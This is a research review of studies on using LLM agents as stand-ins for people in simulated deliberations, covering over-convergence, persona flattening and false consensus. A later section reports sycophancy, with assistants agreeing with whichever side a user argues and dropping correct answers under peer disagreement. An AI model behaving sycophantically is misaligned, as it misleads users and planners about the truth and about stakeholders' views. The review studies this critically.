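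Across all 100 groups, using the last recorded choices, 11% of the human groups agreed on the correct cards and 13% on wrong ones. In chat mode, 54% of the simulated groups agreed on the correct cards and 32% on wrong ones. In reasoning mode, 84% agreed on the correct cards and 12% on wrong ones.

The reasoning agents were good at the puzzle but poor stand-ins for the participants. Only 17.1% of them kept their assigned answer, compared with 34.6% of the chat agents. The share of individual reasoning agents with the right answer rose from 11% to 85% during the discussion, while among people it rose only to 33%. These agents seem to have drifted toward the answer the model could already give, much as the simulated Republicans drifted toward the model's own opinion.

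### Stopping rules, new words and hidden messages

The replays ended early once the agents agreed, which might have caught them at a moment of agreement that would not have lasted. The agents may also have recognised a famous puzzle. Shao tested both possibilities, and then tested how much the agents' agreement depended on reading each other's messages. These are the rates of full consensus across all 100 groups:

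| Version of the replay | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| No early stopping | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Letters and numbers replaced by words | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| No early stopping, other agents' messages hidden | 31.0% | 91.0% |

Early stopping made almost no difference. Changing the cards also hardly affected how often the agents agreed, but it greatly changed which answer they agreed on. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same. In reasoning mode, 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer and only 24.7% on the right one. In chat mode, 43.3% agreed on a wrong answer and 36.7% on the right one. The reasoning groups were unanimous 98.7% of the time, but that rate alone would not reveal that most of them were wrong.

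It is less clear why they were mistaken. The new words have meanings of their own, and a rule about them reads less naturally than a rule about vowels and even numbers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the subject matter of a Wason task affects models' answers, as it does people's. A model might, for example, pair maple with birch because both are trees. If every agent made the same association, they would all agree without persuading one another.

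Hiding the messages helps separate persuasion from shared habits, as it did in the discussions of electric-car subsidies. The agents still had their starting answers and as many turns as before, but each worked on the puzzle without seeing the others' messages. In chat mode, 31.0% of groups reached full consensus with the messages hidden and 87.0% with them visible. Visible messages raised agreement on the correct cards from 26.3% to 55.0% of groups and agreement on wrong cards from 4.7% to 32.0%, so the agents passed on errors as well as good reasoning.

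When messages were hidden, 91.0% of groups in reasoning mode agreed, always on the correct cards. Most of that mode's agreement on the original puzzle therefore came from each agent finding the solution by itself. When the agents could read each other's messages, all the groups agreed, but 11.7% agreed on a wrong answer. Shao ran the hidden-message test only with the original letters and numbers, so the experiment can't show whether the agents given maple and birch talked each other into the wrong answer or made the same mistake separately.

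Qwen3-14B, a model from another company, also over-converged, though perhaps to a lesser degree. Its groups reached full consensus 65.7% of the time (42.0% on a wrong answer and 23.7% on the right one). Shao compares this with the human rate of 24.0%, which includes the silent members. The excess is only 8.7 points when compared with the 57.0% of human groups in which everyone who wrote something agreed.

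### Telling agents to keep to their role

In the main version, Shao instructed the agents to defend their assigned answer and reminded them of it on every turn. Shao also ran all 100 groups with the instruction alone and with neither the instruction nor the reminders. In chat mode, the rate of full consensus was 98.7% with neither, 81.7% with the instruction alone and 86.0% with both. In reasoning mode, the rates were 100.0%, 96.0% and 96.0%, in the same order.

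Shao had predicted that each addition would bring the agents closer to the human groups on a combined measure of agreement, accuracy and improvement. The instruction did, but adding the reminders brought only 32 of the 100 chat groups and 17 of the 100 reasoning groups closer still. The reminders may have added little because they repeated a starting answer that each agent already had. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but even the best result, 81.7%, is well above the highest human rate under any way of counting.

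The human comparison has its own weakness, because Shao chose the 45 fully participating groups after seeing the results. The preregistered test used all 100 groups and every member's last recorded choice, which gave gaps of 62 and 72 points. Switching to the 45 groups cut the gap by more than a third, so there is less reason to suspect that the change was made to strengthen the result. These groups were also smaller than average, with 3.2 members instead of 3.9, and the gap might be different in larger groups.

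A more serious limit is that all of this evidence comes from one puzzle. An agent that drops a wrong answer after hearing a good argument is acting as a sensible participant would, but a tenants' persona no longer represents the tenants if it stops objecting to the loss of their building. The percentages from the card task therefore can't be applied to disputes about what people want.

### Discussions without a right answer

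Shao tried the same method on a small classroom discussion, in Japanese, about the ethics of using AI to hire people. Twenty students took part in five groups; eight of the students had experience of job hunting and 12 did not. The students rated their opinions on five questions, and Shao measured the distance between the average ratings of those with and without job-hunting experience. This distance fell from 2.6 before they read the course material to 0.6 after the discussion.

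The agents started from the students' ratings just before the discussion and were too stubborn. Without reminders of their starting opinions, they closed the distance by only about a quarter as much as the students did from that point on. With reminders they moved further, although reminders should have had the opposite effect. Shao ran each version only once, so the differences between versions could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that simulated groups can also agree too little, which would hide agreements that the real parties could have reached.

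A much larger comparison found too much agreement on questions of opinion as well. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,832 people in the United States and gave each of 708 groups of four one of 107 contested statements, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified." It kept the 697 groups whose members all finished the discussion and stayed on topic. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave a reason. They then met each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post and chatting for four minutes each time. Afterward, they gave a second private rating.

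For each participant, Chuang and colleagues created an agent with the same demographic profile, starting opinion, reason and first post, then let the agents continue the discussion among themselves. They measured convergence by how far the standard deviation of a group's ratings fell. If a group's ratings go from 1, 2, 5 and 6 to 2, 2, 5 and 5, the standard deviation falls by about 0.6. The table gives the average fall in the standard deviation of the private ratings, before and after the models were fine-tuned on messages that real participants wrote.

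| | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The people hardly converged. Chuang and colleagues fitted a version of the DeGroot averaging model to the human discussions, and the best fit gave a person's private opinion about 92% of the weight in each round and the partner's latest post 8%. The agents moved toward their partners' positions more readily than the people did. In one discussion, a participant was certain that news organisations report badly on the government, and was just as certain after three conversations. The Llama agent standing in for this participant said it had changed its mind and ended up certain that they do a good job.

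The excess convergence was less consistent in the public posts. On a separate set of 32 topics, the spread of opinion in Llama's posts fell by 0.10, about the same as for people. The spread in its private ratings fell by 0.47, compared with 0.08 for people. A transcript can therefore look realistic even when the agents' private answers have converged far too much.

These results make it unlikely that agents become stubborn whenever a question has no right answer, which is one way to read the classroom discussion. The classroom agents may have looked stubborn partly because the students changed their minds so much. Chuang and colleagues recruited strangers who barely changed their minds, and a moderately flexible agent looks easily swayed next to them. The two studies also measured different things: Shao tracked the distance between two kinds of student, while Chuang and colleagues tracked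 the spread within each group.

Chuang and colleagues' work also helps explain why the reminders in the card task added so little. When they removed the starting opinion and first post from the memory of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the spread of private ratings fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. An agent evidently needs some record of its participant's initial opinion, but once it has one, repeating it on every turn may make little difference.

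Fine-tuning did far more than either, bringing all three models much closer to the human level of convergence. It also helped on topics absent from the training data, though it helped Qwen less, and the spread of Qwen's opinions still fell by 0.30. The gains may be slightly overstated because Chuang and colleagues used discussions from the test set to decide which stage of the training to keep. After fine-tuning, Llama's final private ratings still differed from the participants' by about one point on the six-point scale, down from 1.8, so a simulated meeting can have a realistic spread of opinion and still assign the tenants a view they don't hold.

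## Simulated Korean citizens and a real poll on two nuclear reactors

In the card task and the discussions of contested statements, each agent began with a real participant's answer. Someone who simulates a meeting because the parties are absent usually has no such answers, so the model has to supply the opening opinions too. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used Korean policy questions and six language models to test whether personas begin with the opinions of the public they represent, and whether their later changes of opinion depend on hearing each other. They then simulated a real 2017 citizen panel on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors.

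### 640 personas answer a national survey

Jang and colleagues chose 640 personas from a public collection of fictional Korean citizens whose make-up follows census data. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each had a short life story. The researchers took eight questions from two national surveys, four about the environment and four about the country's low birth rate, and reduced each to a choice between two policies. The personas answered at temperature 0, the setting at which a model writes its most probable answer.

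The table gives the percentage choosing the first policy in each pair. The simulated answers are from GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, and the last column shows what it chose without any persona.

| Choice | People | Personas | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 100 |
| Stronger environmental penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 18 |
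| Adapting to climate change over switching to renewables | 70 | 97 | 1 |
| Renewable-energy technology over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 100 |
| Flexible work for parents over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare services over a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 100 |
| Tax breaks for families over cash | 56 | 11 | 0 |
| Easier home loans over reserved housing for families | 53 | 98 | 49 |

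The personas' answers differed from the survey results by 31 percentage points on average, and were often nearly unanimous where people were divided. Six of these personas would all agree about flexible work before they began discussing it, although about four in ten people leaned the other way. The average gap ranged from 23 to 31 points across the six models, and was 33 points when GPT-6-sol played Americans answering Pew survey questions.

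GPT-6-sol's personas did not capture the differences between demographic groups, which they could have done even while missing the national average. In 110 comparisons between two groups, they matched the real survey's order of support 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. On environmental penalties, for example, personas aged 60 and over were less supportive than the youngest ones, but in the real survey the older group was slightly more supportive.

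Adding demographic details to the personas narrowed the average gap, but adding a life story as well did not narrow it further. The gap was 41 points with no persona, 39 when the instruction said only that the model was a South Korean citizen, 30 when it also gave sex, age, education and region, and 31 when it included the life story too.

The personas had chosen between two policies, while the real respondents had chosen from longer lists, which might have made the comparison unfair. Jang and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-6-sol's personas the original questionnaire. The gap was still 31 points on the seven questions they could compare. On housing, 98.8% of personas put building dedicated homes among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real respondents.

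Personas within a group also differed little in their answers to the original questionnaire. On three environmental questions, each with eight or nine options, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas matched on the same attributes. The personas had different life stories, but the differences seldom affected their answers.

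### Why personas from one group sound alike

Earlier models had the same problem in longer, free-form answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Each group and each model gave 100 answers to questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The non-binary participants also described using more than one set of pronouns and arguments about who counts as non-binary.

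Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the words that usually come next, so the model gives common answers too often and rare ones too seldom. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a model that had learned its training text perfectly would produce rare answers as often as they occur there. Later training on preferred answers may narrow the range further. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied especially little, but the flattening also appeared, to a lesser degree, in a small model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training examples.

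The temperature setting is another possible cause. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% for every persona in a group, every persona will give that answer at temperature 0. But when Jang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the average gap from the survey stayed at 31 points. Wang and colleagues tried even higher temperatures with GPT-4, which began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

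Wang and colleagues also found that some personas sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions a group may well come from someone outside it. GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision. A tenant persona might likewise repeat what landlords and journalists write about tenants, and several such personas could agree for reasons that no tenant would give.

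### Debates compared with sealed monologues

In the second stage, Jang and colleagues had six personas debate a question, three on each side according to their survey answers. Each persona spoke once in each of three rounds, in the same format as Taubenfeld and colleagues' partisans, and answered a private survey before the debate and after every round.

Depending on the model, 41 to 50% of agents changed sides. To find out whether they were responding to each other, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents again in a sealed monologue. Each agent took three turns as before but saw only its own earlier ones, so no other agent could persuade or pressure it. In this condition, 39 to 44% still changed sides.

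The next table shows how many of the six agents favoured the first policy after three rounds, averaged over the rooms that GPT-6-sol ran. Every room started with three in favour. Flexible work is missing because too few personas opposed it to fill a room.

| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
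| Climate adaptation or renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare or curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Home loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

On most questions, a group of agents that began evenly divided ended nearly unanimous, whether they could read each other's words (debate) or not (monologue). For five of the six models, Jang and colleagues could rule out an average difference of half an agent or more between debate and monologue. They could not for Qwen-3.8-flash, but its difference was still less than one agent.

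These averages may understate the effect of conversation. If three agents would abandon their side even when alone, all six would agree without a debate, so a debate can't add much. The question on environmental penalties is a better test because the personas were initially divided on it, and it showed the largest difference between debates and monologues. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. When Jang and colleagues compared GPT-6-sol's rooms one at a time, the difference between each debate and its monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. The other agents did have some influence, but very little of it was needed for the rooms to reach agreement.

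Since 97% of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred climate adaptation, the three opponents in each room came from the remaining 3%, and such unusual answers may change when the question is repeated. Jang and colleagues checked this by repeating the survey without letting the agents speak. About 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. So the agents changed sides mainly after writing something, even when they had nothing from other agents to read.

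The starting split made little difference to GPT-6-sol either. On six of the seven questions, rooms ended in nearly the same place whether all, half or none of the agents had started on a given side. In an extreme case with another model, GPT-6-luna, all six agents began by preferring a better curriculum and ended up preferring more childcare. Averaging their opinions could not have produced this change, so it looks like the pull toward an anchor that Pokharel and Dantu described.

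The debates sometimes ended on the opposite side from the model's own view. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost always chose renewables over climate adaptation, and it usually did the same as an unspecified Korean citizen. Most of the 640 personas had favoured adaptation, however, and the debates ended with nearly everyone in favour of it. The debates on climate technology also ended opposite the model's own view. In both cases, the agents moved toward what the model typically writes for a detailed Korean persona, which can differ from what it writes without one. Screening for false consensus by asking the model for its own opinion would have missed both.

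### Restating the starting position

The researchers kept the agents' answers to the first survey on file but did not include them in the prompts for these debates. An agent could therefore contradict its earlier answer with nothing in the prompt to show that its position had changed.

Jang and colleagues therefore added one line to the first-round prompt stating which side the agent supported. Across models, the share of agents that changed sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%, and for GPT-6-sol it fell from 48% to zero. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening turn worked about as well.

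The line seems to take effect through what the agent writes afterwards. When Jang and colleagues hid an agent's own turns from it during the private survey, many of the changes came back, in 14% to 65% of agents depending on the model and set-up. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, hiding the turns of another agent on the same side had no such effect. The agent may be trying to stay consistent, may have persuaded itself by producing reasons, or may read its earlier turns as an instruction, but the experiment doesn't show which.

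The number of agents who changed sides therefore depends partly on how much of their own record they could see. Agents that kept their side were not necessarily accurate, because the line also kept most agents in place when the researchers assigned sides using the survey percentages instead of the personas' own answers. A tenants' persona with such a line would probably keep objecting even to an offer that real tenants would accept.

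### Debate-quality scores, and the DelibSim benchmark

A reader of the transcripts would have had trouble telling which agents had changed their minds. Jang and colleagues had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each turn on measures from research on political debate: how well speakers justify their views, whether they appeal to the common good, how respectful they are and whether they respond to earlier points. GPT-6-sol's debates looked healthy, as agents responded to each other more as the rounds went on, and by the end each had given about four distinct reasons instead of two.

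The sealed monologues scored slightly higher than the debates on justification, common good and respect, even though their speakers had no one to address. Rooms in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high as an ordinary debate on everything except common good. On respect, which is scored from 0 to 2, they averaged 1.95, compared with 1.25 for an ordinary debate. The scoring was rough, especially for justification, on which two of the researchers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Better scoring would not necessarily help, because an agent can reply courteously whether or not it was persuaded. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes the same difficulty with simulations in general, since a transcript alone doesn't show whether an agent changed its position in response to evidence or as a side effect of the prompt.

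*Can LLMs deliberate?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduced DelibSim, a benchmark that also measures the outcome. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes its 1,980 runs in more detail. Groups of five agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy, Swiss healthcare and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The runs used 11 configurations of recent models, and in a third of the runs the agents filled in the survey twice without a discussion. The agents averaged 2.94 on a scale of debate quality from 0 to 4, and people at a European deliberative event, who had discussed other topics, averaged 2.98.

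The outcome measure is the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of statements about the topic and ranks a few policies. For each pair of participants, one correlation shows how similar their ratings are and another how similar their rankings are. The index is then

index = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign)

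Suppose a tenant's and a shopkeeper's ratings have a correlation of 0.8, but their rankings of the plans for the street have a correlation of only 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the index for this pair is 0. If a discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about both, with a correlation of −0.6 each time, score 1, the maximum. The index is high when people who share reasons also share conclusions, not simply when they agree, so it is useful where agreement may be false.

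In the human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10. When the agents were given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by about 0.03, which was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many topics. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on the Fremantle bridge, a local and practical question. The index fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The contrast between practical and ethical questions is tentative because there were only 12 topics.

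The agents also disagreed less to begin with. DelibSim measures variety as the average distance between participants' full sets of survey answers. This distance fell from 18.8 to 17.6 among people, but rose slightly from about 6.5 among the agents. The simulated groups did not converge on this measure, because their answers were already close together at the start. They were close partly because the agents in the main runs had no personas and all received the same instructions.

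Flechtner tried personas in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, basing each persona on a cluster of real participants with similar answers. Variety rose to 27.7, well above the human level, and this time the agents kept their policies. Their agreement on the statements increased about as much as it did among people. Their agreement on the policies did not increase, although among people it rose more than agreement on the statements.

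The index did not go up, which counts against Flechtner's suggestion that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told each agent to adopt its viewpoint consistently, much like the line that kept the Korean agents' positions fixed. The personas were also exaggerated, because each one described the five statements on which its cluster differed most from the average. On one topic, a cluster of one person and a cluster of 14 each got one seat in five. These groups avoided false consensus, but they may have overstated how far apart the real participants were.

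### Replaying the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, stopped work on Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors that were 28.8% complete. After an outcry, he asked a citizens' panel what to do. According to Participedia, an online archive of cases of public participation, the panel's members received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 online lectures, then attended a three-day meeting where they heard presentations from both sides, talked in moderated groups of nine or ten, and sent questions to the advocates. Jung (2017) reported in The Korea Times that 59.5% of the 471 members finally voted to resume construction.

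Jang and colleagues measure support as the share for resuming among those who took a side, leaving out the undecided. On this measure, support in the real panel was 57.0% at the outset, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the three days. But the undecided share fell from 35.8% at the outset to 3.3% at the end, so support for resuming grew from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The head of the commission also told reporters that many members in their 20s and 30s had changed their views.

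For the replay, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's instructions included its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a paragraph of arguments from each side, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction.

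| | At the outset | After the arguments | After the debate | After a sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

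All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. GPT-4.1-mini's majority was so narrow that it could be chance, but its final support for construction was still clearly below the real panel's. The six panels began 60 points apart and finished within 19 points of each other. A planner who ran all six and took their agreement on halting as confirmation would have been misled. As with the policy debates, the sealed monologues ended close to the debates, at most 9 points away. These percentages show where opinions went, but not how often the groups of six became unanimous.

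The agents were better here than in the national surveys at identifying which of two groups was more supportive. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Information about each respondent's party probably helped. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

The agents received two short paragraphs and exchanged three rounds of messages, while the real respondents had a month of study and a three-day meeting with advocates and moderators. That difference could explain why the agents responded differently to the arguments, but it can't explain the first column, because the real respondents hadn't received any materials at that point either. The first column is more likely a result of describing each agent by just five attributes. Two engineers of the same age, sex,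 province and party can disagree about a reactor, but their agents' instructions wouldn't reflect that. The three-day meeting didn't shift the real panel's balance, so agents that started at the right level and kept their opinions would have matched it. The replay covers only one decision in one country, and Jang and colleagues' American test didn't go beyond the survey.

When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel in the real poll recommended resuming, but their personas' responses did not reflect this. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real result, though it shifted some results a long way. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, although the arguments were the same apart from a few place names.

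Telling each agent its respondent's real initial opinion brought the final figures to between 43% and 54%. Most of this improvement came from agents repeating what they had been told. Of the agents given this information, 30 to 49% had just expressed a conflicting view, and 88 to 100% of those ended up on the side of the respondent's initial opinion.

### The same argument from a peer, an expert or oneself

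Sycophancy is a natural explanation for easy agreement, since each persona may be giving in to the others. Jang and colleagues tested this by showing each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position. They kept the wording the same but labeled the argument as coming from another participant, an expert, the agent's own last turn, or nobody in particular. The table gives the percentage of agents that switched to the side the argument supported.

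| Model | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

In every model, the participant label made the argument less effective than no label, and in five of the six it was the weakest label. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the agents were mainly giving in to each other. Even the 10 to 20% of agents that switched in most models may overstate the influence of a peer, because each agent's current position came from an earlier run, and in the policy survey 5 to 30% of answers changed when the models answered again.

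The 81 to 93% who followed their "own" words may not have been persuaded either, because an agent that reads a statement under its own name can infer which side it is supposed to be on and answer accordingly. This would explain why one restated line kept agents from changing position, and why agents drifted when they had only their own turns to read. For example, a tenants' persona might open by politely conceding that the street needs new homes, build on that sentence when it rereads it in the next round, and support the plan by the third round, even though the developer has said nothing.

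The test used a single statement at a time, so five other agents repeating the same point might have more effect. Conversation clearly mattered in the card task, at least in chat mode. Those agents could see their starting answers, and the puzzle had a correct solution, so they had an answer to abandon and a reason to abandon it. The Korean agents in the unlabelled debates had neither, and they reached agreement largely on their own.

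## How often agents change an answer because others disagree

To measure how often agents change an answer because others disagree, researchers have to leave out changes the agents would have made anyway.

Preference training is one reason to expect agents to give way. When a user states a mistaken belief, a person comparing two replies may prefer the one that politely agrees, either because they miss the mistake or because they find agreement more pleasant than correction. The training records which reply they chose but not why, so the model becomes slightly more likely to agree with later users. In a simulated discussion, it may also become more likely to agree with other agents.

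*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the early evidence that assistants tend to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, credit that paper and others with establishing this tendency. They also cite Hong and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model to behave as a helpful assistant increased its sycophancy in longer conversations, although larger models were less sycophantic.

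### Thirteen assistants under pressure

Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, ranging from the death penalty to the shape of the Earth. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. Each conversation lasted five turns. In one set, the user asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed increasingly hard for it. In the other, the user argued for a side without ever asking what the assistant thought. Another model judged from the last reply whether the assistant ended up supporting the claim.

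An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both the supporter and the opponent. The table gives the percentage of topics on which this happened.

| Assistant | User asks for its opinion | User argues for a side |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 13 | 50.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
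| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

Nogueira and colleagues write in their summary that arguing triggers sycophancy at two to three times the rate of asking, but the medians differ by a factor of only about 1.6. The higher median may also be too high, because when the user argued, the judge looked at whether the assistant conceded the user's points. An assistant that granted several good arguments could therefore count as having changed sides. Most of the researchers work at Maritaca AI, which offers two of the tested models, but those two scored 92.1% and 78.9% for sycophancy under argument, so there is little sign of favouritism.

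The low rates for Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that a commercial assistant doesn't have to be this pliable. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which is plausible, but they didn't compare differently trained versions of the same model. The topic also mattered. Asked directly, the large assistants mostly kept to the scientific consensus, but on euthanasia, online betting and veganism nearly all of them agreed with the user, whichever side the user took. A dispute over a street plan is more like those three topics than like a question with a scientific consensus.

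The rates in the table can't simply be applied to a panel of agents, for two reasons. These assistants were talking to a user and had no position of their own to defend. Also, the Korean agents found the same argument less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from another participant than when it had no label.

### Changing an answer with no one else in sight

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The agents first answered separately, and they disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of those had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

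Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its own first answer. In the first run, it reconsidered the question alone. In the second, it saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasons as well. This let Hao and colleagues check whether an agent that changed its answer after seeing the others' answers also changed it when alone.

| What the agent did | Cases |
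|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 |
| Kept it alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers | 960 |
| Kept it in both of those runs, but took a peer's answer after seeing reasons | 487 |
| Kept it in all three runs | 1,687 |
| Anything else | 143 |

In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing any peer's answer (reconsideration instability). In 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where it kept its answer when alone, the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen.

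Agents changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing the other agents' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases the same agent had also changed its answer when alone. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted every change as conformity, making the other agents seem much more influential than they were.

Some of the 960 adoptions may also have happened by chance. Each agent reconsidered its answer alone only once, and an agent that kept its answer might have changed it on a second attempt. The other four agents were copies of the same model answering the same question, so a random change would often match one of their answers.

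The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If personas in a simulated meeting are told to reconsider after every round, some will therefore change their positions even if nobody says anything persuasive.

Hao and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro test with two other models. The last column below follows from their counts.

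| Model | Changed when alone | Took a peer's answer, among those stable alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often when it could see the others' answers (47.8%) than when it reconsidered alone, possibly because the visible answers steadied an otherwise erratic model. For such a model, a high rate of change during a debate is a particularly poor measure of peer pressure.

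### Corrections, errors and the lone dissenter

Because the questions had right answers, Hao and colleagues could also tell whether a change was an improvement.

| Source of the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

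Of the 960 adoptions, 349 (36%) were corrections, only slightly more than the 295 new errors. Many agents had no correct answer to copy. In 891 of the 1,811 cases where an agent was wrong and kept its answer when alone, none of the other four was right.

Agents were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. An agent switched to a wrong answer 6.3% of the time when three of the other four agents shared its correct one, and 68.4% of the time when none did. With no support, the rate rose to 95.9% if the agent could also read the others' reasons. The last two figures come from only 98 cases, but they are worrying for a stakeholder panel, where the tenants may be the only party whose homes are at risk.

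Longer messages weren't always more persuasive. In a separate test on cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, Hao and colleagues showed each model a peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64.8% of the time when the peer only asserted that it was correct, and 78.2% when the peer added text that looked like reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same kind of added text lowered the rate from 23.8% to 11.8%. Both models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation, at 87.0% for GPT-4o and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

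Hao and colleagues then tried to make agents resist peer influence. They used only information available after the first round to predict which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. Among these agents, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1. The largest fall, 5.5 points, was in adoptions that replaced one wrong answer with another, which can't affect accuracy. Overall accuracy did not detectably change.

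The prediction showed which agents were likely to follow others, but not whether the others were right. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and were likely to abandon it. Prompting these agents to be independent raised their accuracy by 14.6 points. A negotiation has no answer key, so an instruction to resist influence will discourage sensible concessions as well as false ones.

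Exchanging reasons also did little to improve the group's decision. A majority vote of the five agents was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether they had debated or reconsidered alone, but debating used 57% more tokens.

### Three ways a debate can fail

Debates between copies of a model can also go wrong in ways other than agents copying each other. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten agents debate for three rounds, with each team built on one of three small open models. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult subjects in MMLU. For comparison, agents in other teams revised their answers alone or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems.

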